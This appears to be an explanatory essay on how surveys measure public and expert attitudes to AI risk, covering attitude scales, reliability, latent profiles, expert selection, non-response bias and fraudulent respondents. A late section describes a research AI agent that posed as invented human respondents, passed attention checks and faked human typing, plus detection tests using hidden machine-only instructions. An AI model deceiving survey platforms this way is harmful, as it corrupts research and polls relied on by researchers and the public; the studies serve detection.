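Campaigners want to know which worries would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw a typical message three or four times.

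Messages about jobs and children scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of the six themes. The researchers, who work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

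This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important. But it measures only relative appeal, so one theme has to come last even if all six, or none, would move people to act. The test also did not record whether anyone acted, nor did it examine the suggested reasons.

Three messages are a small sample of what campaigners could say about extinction. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's average score, which was around zero (the middle of the scale) without it. A low score for existential risk also doesn't mean that people think it unlikely, because someone may expect a catastrophe but doubt that a petition would prevent it.

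## Attitude scales and types of respondent

The wording of a single question can push answers in one direction, and a respondent may misread the question or click the wrong box. Psychologists therefore often ask ten or twenty questions about the same attitude and average the answers. They call the set a scale and each question an item. Averaging tends to cancel out random slips and reduces the effect of any one question's wording. It doesn't cancel an error that affects every answer, such as a habit of agreeing with statements.

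### Building a scale

One widely translated example is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS). Schepman and Rodway describe its development in *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. They wrote 16 positive statements, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and 16 negative ones, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". In May 2019, 100 British adults recruited through an opt-in site, nearly all of them working, rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers excluded one man who failed all 11 attention checks, such as rating his agreement that a chair is an animal.

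The next step was factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If people who find AI exciting also tend to want it in their own jobs, both answers count as signs of one underlying factor. An item's loading shows how closely its answers follow a factor. Schepman and Rodway dropped seven items that correlated very weakly with several others. They then dropped four with loadings below 0.4 and one that followed two factors about equally, which left 12 positive and 8 negative items.

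This procedure keeps the items whose answers correlate with each other, and these are not always the ones that matter most to people. Of the 99 respondents, 75 agreed that AI threatens job security, more than agreed with any other negative statement, yet that item is not in the final scale. A statement that both fans and critics of AI agree with does little to distinguish them.

The positive and negative items formed two separate factors. After Schepman and Rodway reversed the negative scores, the two factors correlated at 0.59, so people who saw more good in AI tended to see less bad, but with many exceptions. A single general factor accounted for only 48% of what the items had in common, far below the 85% that would have justified one overall score. The researchers therefore advise against averaging all 20 items.

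Later studies mostly agree that the scale has two factors. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* compared models using a fit index on which 1 is perfect and 0.90 is a common minimum. A one-factor model scored 0.63 and a two-factor model 0.85, or 0.93 after adjustments. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, also found two factors in the answers of 3,689 Japanese respondents, after removing an item with a low loading.

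The number of factors is still partly the researchers' choice. The ATTARI-12, another questionnaire, treats attitudes to AI as a single construct. Agreement bias could also explain some of the split in the GAAIS. People who agree with most statements score high on both the positive and the negative items, which weakens the negative correlation between the two sets even if people's real attitudes vary along a single scale from negative to positive.

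### Do the items agree with each other?

Researchers usually report a scale's internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items, the formula is:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the totals)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The table applies the formula to invented answers (1 to 5) for the three fear items of the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence (ATAI) scale. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* gives the wording of the items.

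| Respondent | "I fear artificial intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind" | "Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 17 |

The item variances add up to 7, so alpha is 3 ÷ 2 × (1 − 7 ÷ 17) = 0.88. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would also be about 7, and alpha would be close to zero.

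Another respondent, Ruth, expects heavy job losses but thinks extinction very unlikely. She answers 2, 1 and 5, and including her lowers alpha to 0.73. Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.7. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* reports alphas of 0.65 and 0.66 for the ATAI's two factors and describes them as acceptable for so few items.

A longer scale can have a higher alpha even when its items agree less. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* reports 0.77 for the ATAI's three fear items, and Schepman and Rodway report 0.83 for the GAAIS's eight negative ones. From these alphas, the average correlation between two items works out to roughly 0.53 for the shorter scale and 0.38 for the longer one.

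A high alpha also doesn't show what the items measure, so researchers compare the scores with other measures. Schepman and Rodway compared GAAIS scores with answers to an older questionnaire about technology in general. People with high positive scores on the GAAIS also tended to be optimistic about technology (a correlation of 0.58), but the correlation with comfort using technology was much weaker (0.20). The researchers also took 42 uses of AI from newspaper stories and asked people how comfortable they were with each. Those answers strongly predicted general attitudes toward AI.

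### Which scales ask about catastrophe?

A third instrument, the AI Anxiety Scale by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, has four factors: anxiety about learning to use AI, anxiety about losing jobs to it, "sociotechnical blindness" (fears of misuse and loss of control), and "AI configuration" (fear of humanlike machines).

| Scale | Items | Factors | Sample item | Item closest to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
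| GAAIS | 20 | Positive, negative | "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" | AI might take control of people |
| ATAI | 5 | Acceptance, fear | "I trust artificial intelligence" | AI will destroy humankind |
| AI Anxiety Scale | 21 | Learning, job replacement, sociotechnical blindness, AI configuration | Fear that AI may replace humans | AI may get out of control and malfunction |

Only the ATAI has an item directly about the end of humanity, and it is a poor measure of how probable people think that is. The item states that AI *will* destroy humankind, so someone who puts the probability at 20%, four times the median in AI Impacts' expert survey, should disagree with it. The fear score then averages this answer with two others, one of them about job losses. Someone who answers 1 on destroying humankind and 5 on job losses gets the same score as someone who answers 5 and 1, if both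 answer 3 on the remaining item, although only the second person is sure that AI will destroy humankind.

The nearest item in the GAAIS has the opposite problem, because its claim is only that AI *might* take control of people, and almost anything might happen. Of the 99 respondents, 44 agreed and 36 disagreed. Some other items would also misclassify someone who fears AI because it is so capable. Agreeing that AI can perform better than humans raises the positive score, and disagreeing that AI makes many errors lowers the negative one. This scoring suited the 2019 sample, in which people who thought AI was capable tended to like it.

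The AI Anxiety Scale covers loss of control, but a high overall score can come largely from dread of learning new software. Schepman and Rodway (2026) cut the GAAIS to ten items in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. A shorter scale fits more easily into a survey but has even less room for questions about specific dangers.

### Does a score mean the same everywhere?

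Suppose Germans and Americans fear AI equally, but the German word for "fear" sounds stronger, so Germans answer one point lower on that item. On a three-item scale, their average will be a third of a point lower, and a newspaper may report that Germans are calmer about AI.

Measurement invariance means that a scale works in the same way in different groups. Researchers test for it in stages:

- Configural invariance: the same items form the same factors in each group.
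- Metric invariance: each item also has the same loading in each group.
- Scalar invariance: people with the same underlying attitude also give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

Comparing the average scores of two countries requires the scale to have the same factors, factor loadings and item intercepts in both. Researchers have found the same two factors in German, Chinese and British samples for the Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence (ATAI) scale, but this meets only the first requirement.

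*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of support for military AI in nine countries. Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered the fit index by only 0.002, so metric invariance held. Scalar invariance failed for the single-factor version, because the index dropped by 0.015 and researchers usually accept a drop of no more than 0.01. Researchers can therefore use the scale to test whether people who like AI in general also support its military use, and to compare the strength of that link across countries. A ranking of the countries by average support is less trustworthy, since part of the difference may come from how people in each country understand and answer the items.

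The results of a test apply only to the scale and groups tested. In *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested a Chinese version of the ATTARI-12 on 920 undergraduates, comparing men with women and students of different disciplines. Their results cannot show whether Chinese and German scores are comparable.

The same problem arises when comparing results from different years. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2019, so a person whose attitude has not changed may now disagree that AI systems make many errors. She would then seem to have become less negative on the GAAIS.

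### Sorting people by their pattern of answers

A scale gives each person a score, whereas latent profile analysis sorts people into types by their pattern of answers across several questions. The same approach is called latent class analysis when the answers are categories instead of numbers. The analyst assumes that the population contains a certain number of hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. Software then finds the group sizes and typical answers that best fit the data, and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group.

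Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the ambivalent group, 80% of people call a certain benefit of AI likely and 80% call a certain risk likely. In the positive group, the shares are 90% and 20%. Someone who calls both likely could come from either:

- Ambivalent: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32
- Positive: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09

The probability that this person is ambivalent is 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.09), or 78%. Multiplying the shares assumes that, within each group, a person's answers to the two questions are unrelated.

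Bao, Calice and Brossard applied the method to AI scientists and the public in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report the shares in the table. The descriptions of the types come from an earlier analysis in Bao's dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

| Type | Benefits seem | Risks seem | Scientists | Public |
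|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | High | Low | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | Low | High | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The dissertation seems to use the same survey of scientists, since both had 2,352 respondents and an 8% response rate. In March and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Bao wrote to researchers at American institutions who had published AI papers. Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The benefits included a stronger economy and better health. The risks included job losses, greater inequality, threats to personal liberty and some people gaining too much power. None of the ten was extinction or loss of control over AI, so "high risk" here does not mean a high risk of either.

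The scientists saw about as much risk from AI as the public did, and the two groups differed mainly in the benefits they expected. On average, the scientists rated the chance that AI would give some people too much power at 5.2, compared with 5.1 in a public survey from early 2020, and both groups rated the threat to liberty at 4.6. But the scientists rated the benefit to the economy at 5.2, while the public rated it at 3.7.

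### Where a single line puts the ambivalent

A single scale from pessimism to optimism can give ambivalent and indifferent people the same score. Suppose a researcher subtracts each person's risk rating from their benefit rating. A positive person who rates benefit 6 and risk 2 scores +4, and a sceptic with the reverse ratings scores −4. An ambivalent person who rates both 6 scores 0, and so does an indifferent person who rates both 2. A survey question with a middle option, like Pew's on concern and excitement, also groups ambivalent and indifferent people together.

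If everyone who is ambivalent, ambiguous or indifferent landed near the middle of the line, the middle would hold 69.9% of scientists (40.9 + 28.8 + 0.2) and 70.2% of the public (21.2 + 45.9 + 3.1). The two groups would look almost identical there, even though most of the scientists in the middle expect large effects in both directions and most of the public there give moderate ratings to both. The line would still correctly show that optimists outnumber pessimists among scientists and that pessimists outnumber optimists among the public.

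Ambivalent and indifferent respondents would both land near the middle of the line, but they differ in other opinions too. In Bao's dissertation, scientists rated their concern that AI would worsen racial discrimination on a five-point scale. The average was 3.89 among sceptics, 3.29 among the ambivalent, 2.97 among the ambiguous and 2.35 among the indifferent, so the ambivalent were closer to the sceptics than to the indifferent. The ambivalent were also more likely than the indifferent to want citizens to have a say in regulation (78% versus 61%).

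Respondents classed as "ambivalent" may not feel torn. Some psychologists measure ambivalence by asking people whether they feel conflicted, but Bao did not ask this. Ruth expects both great benefits and serious job losses, and may feel no tension between the two. Some of the 40.9% may also tend to call everything likely.

### Who decides how many types there are?

Researchers have to decide how many groups to report and what to call them, and Bao's dissertation shows how much the results depend on the method. Bao merged the seven answers into three levels before using latent class analysis, left out two of the ten effects, and excluded some respondents whose work was not on AI. The ambivalent share was 41%, nearly the same as in the later article. But 21% of scientists were classed as sceptical, compared with 9.5% in the article, and only 9% as ambiguous, compared with 28.8%.

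Results for the public vary as well. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues found no purely positive group among 2,700 Americans surveyed in 2020, but they did find a "tepid" group, 24% of the sample, that saw slightly more benefit than risk. The dissertation used that study to compare the public with scientists, and Bao acknowledges that analysing the two samples separately made it hard to keep the labels consistent. She suggests analysing them together.

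Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans using answers to a Pew survey from August 2024. Six of the nine questions were about specific concerns: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses. The other three covered excitement or concern, trust and regulation. The researchers settled on four types:

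- Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), who were mostly "very concerned".
- Extreme Alarm (29.1%), who were mostly "extremely concerned".
- Moderate Skeptics (17.5%), who were mostly "somewhat concerned".
- AI Ambivalent (10.6%), who were the least concerned and the most excited.

Rafe and colleagues tried models with one to seven groups, and the statistical fit improved with each added group. They stopped at four because the improvement was slowing and because one group in the five-group model held 1.5% of the sample, below their minimum of 5%. That rule would also have excluded the indifferent type in the 2025 comparison, which held 0.2% of scientists and 3.1% of the public.

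The share of respondents in each type also depends on which questions are included. When the researchers left out one question at a time, a type's share changed by up to 8.5 percentage points. The confidence interval for the largest type, 41.2% to 44.2%, does not account for this variation.

Rafe and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that Americans form distinct types instead of ranging along one line of concern. Three of the four types look like steps on that line, from "somewhat" to "very" to "extremely" concerned, and distrust of AI in important decisions rises in the same order, from 46% to 68% to 79%. Some people may also tend to choose the same point on every answer scale. The model assumes that answers within a type are unrelated, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated this assumption, including pairs that shared an answer format.

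One result breaks the order. Moderate Skeptics had the lowest opinion of AI's driving compared with human driving, lower even than the Extreme Alarm group. The paper attributes this to their distrust of AI, which it says was the second highest, but they rank no higher than third in its own figures.

The names given to groups of respondents can mislead even when the analysis is sound. The "Extreme Alarm" group was identified from questions about matters such as privacy and impersonation, although its name suggests fear of catastrophe. "Ambivalent" means almost opposite things in the two studies. Bao uses it for people who see high risks and high benefits, while Rafe and colleagues use it for the least worried group. Rafe and colleagues did not ask about specific benefits, so they could not identify Bao's type. A journalist comparing the two groups' shares, 21.2% and 10.6%, might wrongly report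 that ambivalence about AI had halved.

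## Who counts as an expert, and who answers

News reports attribute very different estimates to "AI experts". In 2023, the published researchers who answered ESPAI gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or disempowerment caused by AI. In February 2026, a very different group, 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety field, answered a slightly different question and gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment before 2100.

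### Five groups called experts

No exam or licence makes someone an AI expert, so each research team has to draw its own line.

| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Respondents | Whose views the results can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | 2,778 | Researchers who publish prominent technical work |
| UCL, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, 2020–2024 | 4,260 | A wider research community, including people who use AI in other sciences |
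| Pew | People in the United States whom Pew classed as AI experts | 1,013 | American experts, for comparison with the American public |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists | Varies by round | A hand-picked panel whose views researchers can follow over time |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | People attending a summit on existential risk | 59 | Leading figures in one community |

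ESPAI draws its respondents from five conferences and a journal, so a student with one co-authored paper qualifies, but an engineer who builds AI systems at a company and never publishes does not. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the list left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. UCL's definition included social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who apply it. Even so, 77% of UCL's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so neither survey is a good guide to opinion inside AI companies.

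Respondents may also lack expertise in some of what a survey asks about. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents know AI research but have no known special skill at forecasting. A computer vision specialist may have good reasons for her view of what AI will recognise in five years, but no better reasons than an economist for her view of unemployment. LEAP's mixed panel covers more of the relevant subjects, but its average depends on how many economists and AI scientists the organisers invite, and there is no correct ratio.

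### When the selection favours one answer

The safety leaders' figure needs the most care, because people rarely devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. Suppose 500 of 10,000 researchers think catastrophe is likely. If one in ten of them goes into AI safety, and one in a thousand of the other 9,500 does, the safety field has about 60 members. Of these, 50 (84%) think catastrophe is likely, compared with 5% of all researchers.

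Selection narrowed the group further, because the 59 respondents had to accept an invitation to the summit, answer the survey and agree to let the organisers publish their answers. One safety researcher objected that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared a particular outlook, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

Their answers still ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

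The 25% could still be right, since people who have studied a danger for years may know something that others don't. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of very advanced AI gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Surveys of AI researchers may also produce lower figures if people who find the technology alarming avoid working on it. The 25% is evidence that many leaders in AI safety expect a substantial risk, but not that AI experts in general do.

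### Three response rates from one survey

O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 authors and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, to take their survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, puts the same survey's rate at 4%, and each figure is correct under some definition of response rate.

| Stage | UCL | Share of those invited | ESPAI | Share of working addresses |
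|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% | 18,459 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% | 2,778 | 15% |
| Finished | 5,318 | 5.3% | About 2,640 | 14% |
| Analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% | Varies by question | – |

The UCL team's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started its survey. AI Impacts puts that rate at 4% by counting only the people whose answers the UCL team analysed, a fifth fewer than had finished. It compares this 4% with 15% for its own survey, ESPAI, a figure that includes everyone who gave at least one answer. On that comparison, ESPAI's response rate was three and a half times UCL's. It was about twice UCL's when everyone who started is counted for both surveys, and nearly three times when only those who finished are counted.

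ESPAI's response rate also depends on whether failed addresses count as invitations. The team wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. The rate is 15% without the failed addresses and 13.8% with them.

Money probably explains much of the difference. ESPAI paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which paid invitations drew a much higher response than unpaid ones. UCL paid nothing. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but about 10% was normal for invitation lists as long as ESPAI's. ESPAI's 15% is respectable by that standard, but the people who responded may still think differently from those who didn't.

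The formula for non-response bias is:

error = share who did not answer × (result among respondents − result among non-respondents)

Suppose a view is 10 points more common among respondents than among non-respondents. A survey with a 15% response rate would overstate the view by 8.5 points (0.85 × 10), and one with UCL's 4.3% rate would overstate it by 9.6 points. The dispute over whose response rate is higher therefore matters less than it seems, because at such low rates the size of the error depends almost entirely on how much non-respondents differ from respondents.

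### What the missing researchers could think

In ESPAI, 15% of the invited researchers responded, and 38% of those respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence. They make up 5.7% of everyone invited (0.15 × 38%). The share of all invited researchers who held that view could therefore be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents held it, to about 91%, if all of them did (5.7% + 85%).

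These are the only limits that the data guarantee without any assumption about non-respondents, and they are too wide to be useful. Nobody believes that either extreme is true. A more plausible case is that non-respondents were half as likely to hold the view, at 19%. The share among everyone invited would then be about 22%:

(0.15 × 38%) + (0.85 × 19%) = 21.9%

The same method shows how much bias it would take to lower the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes. Among respondents, 57.8% gave a probability of 5% or more. The median among everyone invited would fall below 5% if fewer than 48.6% of non-respondents would have answered that way, about 9 points below the share among respondents. A difference of that size is quite possible.

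At least 64% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero. The overall median would drop to zero only if fewer than about 47% of non-respondents would have done the same. So non-response could easily change the 5% figure, but it is less likely to overturn the finding that a typical researcher would not rule out catastrophe.

### How large is the bias likely to be?

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that worried researchers did not distort the result much. The invitation did not mention risk, and the payment gave people without strong views a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit over the questions on extinction.

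The low drop-out rate is good evidence about people who started the survey, but not about those who never did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read through the questions and then declined to take part. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. A vague invitation could not prevent this, because he had already seen the questions.

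It is unclear how many researchers decline for reasons like his. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts suggests that opinion might account for something like 10% of refusals, though it thinks the true share is lower. If 10% of non-respondents had refused for such reasons and would all have answered below 5%, while the rest resembled the respondents, 53% of everyone invited would still have given 5% or more, so the median would not have fallen below 5%. It would have done so if such people made up about 16% of non-respondents. Two out of 12 is 17%, but 12 people are far too few to show whether the true share is that high.

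AI Impacts' best argument concerns respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm, so committed worriers cannot have produced the 5% by themselves. This check excludes people who were too keen to answer, but it does not account for people like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and did not take part.

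The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Compared with researchers overall, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women were 66% as likely, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, had guessed that busy senior people would be missing, and the citation figure supports her guess. These gaps don't seem to have changed the results much. Respondents in industry and in universities had the same median estimate for extinction or disempowerment. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there had a higher median, 10%, so including more of them would probably have raised the overall median.

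Such comparisons cover only information the team could look up, which doesn't include researchers' opinions of extinction risk. AI Impacts suggests a better test would be to pay some people much more than $50 to take the survey. If the extra money brought in researchers who gave lower probabilities, that would be evidence that the ordinary survey had missed them.

Other objections to ESPAI concern its questions, and would remain even if everyone invited had responded. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions on extinction did not say how it would happen. The UCL team objects to asking researchers for probabilities at all. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that it is worth knowing whether most researchers see an existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask.

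Some critics also distrust AI Impacts because it has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to risks from AI. AI Impacts answers that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, to reduce bias. That is a fair point about recruitment, but funders can also influence which questions get asked.

UCL's survey has weaker protection against non-response bias than ESPAI. The team offered no payment, reported no comparison with people who did not reply, and assumes that some self-selection took place. The 3% who named existential risk are therefore 3% of a small, self-selected group. ESPAI's median also comes from a self-selected group, though a larger one.

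### Experts are more hopeful and expect more harm

LEAP's results from spring 2026 show that whether experts are more optimistic than the public depends on the question. Surveys that ask both groups the same questions seem to show that experts are more optimistic overall. Most of the rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the row on harm comes from the panel's next round.

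| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median probability of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

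The last row gives a probability and the others give shares of people, so figures should only be compared within a row. Experts are more hopeful than the public in the first row and expect more harm in the last. Superforecasters have the highest figures in both rows.

These answers are consistent if experts expect AI to matter more than the public does. The harm event can involve as few as 50 deaths, and a technology that runs hospitals and power grids has more chances to cause one than a technology used mostly to write emails. LEAP's panelists also rated AI's likely importance by 2040, and their ratings support this explanation. They used a ten-point scale on which 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the latest average was 8.06 for experts and 7.25 for the public.

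The groups also differ on how fast AI will improve. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI by the length of software tasks it can complete, in hours of human work. Experts and the public gave similar median forecasts for what AI would manage with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, at 3.4 hours and 3 hours respectively. But the median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected this by 2037. The public seems to expect slower change, with less benefit and less harm.

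The order can change again when the question is about a larger catastrophe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a much lower median probability of AI-caused extinction than either experts or the public did. A group can expect many accidents and still think humanity will survive them.

LEAP's public respondents also look unusually hopeful. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years. Among those who chose either positive or negative, 29% were positive, well below LEAP's 42%. The questions were not identical, but people who repeatedly complete long forecasting surveys may also be keener on technology than the general public. If so, LEAP understates the gap between experts and the public.

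Pew compared the public's views on AI with those of 1,013 experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI's effects, but both groups wanted more regulation.

UCL compared the researchers it surveyed with the British public, using questions from earlier national surveys. Only 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. The two groups agreed much more on harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three.

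One apparent gap in the UCL results arises mostly because more of the public had no opinion. Among university researchers, 47% wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on someone's work, compared with 37% of the British public. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with only about 5% of researchers. Among people with an opinion, the share is about 49% in both groups. The gap on risks and benefits remains when the unsure are excluded, at about 9% against 33%.

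The surveys also differ in where and when they were done. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered in 2024, while the surveys of the public covered Britain in 2023. The UCL team checked its British respondents separately and found no large differences, but this check addresses only the gap in location, not the gap in time.

### Respondents who make things up

Opt-in polls of the public also attract bogus respondents who say yes to everything. Mercer tested three ways to remove them in a survey that asked 15 yes-or-no questions, many about rare experiences. Before any screening, 7% of respondents said yes to at least ten.

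| Screening method | Share of respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15, among those left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Automated checks before the survey | 48% | 2% |
| Matching names to a list of voters | 64% | 12% |

Trap questions worked well against this habit, although some bad answers to open questions remained. The automated checks achieved a similar result but removed nearly half the sample. Matching names to voter records made the problem worse, because half the respondents declined to give their details, perhaps often for privacy, and they were much less likely to be bogus than those who agreed.

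Bogus respondents also lie about who they are. The trap questions were especially likely to catch people who claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic. This may help to explain why people under 30 looked optimistic in YouGov's opt-in sample (33%) but unusually gloomy in two other surveys. Suppose that one in ten of YouGov's "young" respondents was bogus and chose the cheerful answer. The share among the genuine ones would then be about 26%:

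(33 − 10) ÷ 90 = 0.256

Nobody has shown that this happened, and YouGov has its own ways of removing bad respondents. The example shows that bogus answers could explain part of the conflict, but probably not all of it.

### Language models that take surveys

Trap questions, such as whether the respondent has been to space, catch people who click "yes" without reading, but they may not catch a language model that can answer plausibly for an invented respondent. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete whole surveys. The agent began with a made-up age, income and education, kept track of its earlier answers and typed at a human pace, with spelling mistakes. It passed nearly all the standard attention checks and answered "no" when asked if it had done impossible things. When Westwood gave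 it tasks that are easy for a machine but hard for most people, it usually claimed not to know how to do them.

He also calculated that a few dozen fake answers could change the apparent leader in a national poll before a close election. Most poll results on AI are not that close. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 1,549 people, pessimists led optimists by 26 points, so erasing the lead would require adding about 400 fake optimistic answers.

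Westwood showed what an agent can do, not how often agents take surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he and others confuse three things: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that live undetected on a survey platform for months. Living undetected is much harder because the big platforms track each member's behaviour and devices over time. One author works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

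Prolific also funded a study that Retraction Watch describes in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The study used participants with good records, which may have lowered the figures. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and had not let outside researchers examine the tool.

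A later study by university researchers made its methods and data public. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because many humans failed them. The researchers kept the five that caught agents and rarely flagged people. One checked for unnatural typing, and others used instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

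The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests was 6% on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk, and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five online platforms. Among people tested in person, it was 2.4%. The Prolific study also found Mechanical Turk to be by far the worst, but these results suggest more trouble elsewhere than that study's figure of under 1%. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting text from a chatbot, and the samples were small, from 76 to 205 per platform.

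The suspected agents also changed a result about attitudes to AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Without screening the data, a researcher might have reported that online workers are relaxed about this use of AI.

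One agent evaded every test the researchers ran on it, but its designer knew all the tests in advance. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not make money. This makes fraud for profit less of a concern, but someone who wants to influence a poll may be willing to lose money. Fifty answers would cost about $310, plus the work of getting 50 accounts past the platform's checks.

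Real respondents who use chatbots to answer are a separate problem, especially for open questions such as "What worries you most about AI?". *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but if many pasted in a chatbot's reply, researchers who sorted the answers into categories would partly be measuring what the chatbot tends to write about.

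Probability panels are much harder to flood with fake responses, because nobody can sign up for them. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the subject, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees the Center's methods, compares how much someone could earn from each type of panel. Five fake accounts that each took 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 per survey would together earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and could earn about $22. Expert surveys are similarly protected when researchers write to named authors, as the ESPAI and UCL teams did, although a busy author can still ask a chatbot to fill in the answers.

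## What counts as a consensus

Writers on AI use the word "consensus" for at least four different findings:

- A majority: more than half of the people asked give the same answer.
- A preset threshold: agreement reaches a level, such as 75%, that the researchers chose before they asked.
- Low spread: people's estimates lie close to one another.
- Public endorsement: people sign the same text.

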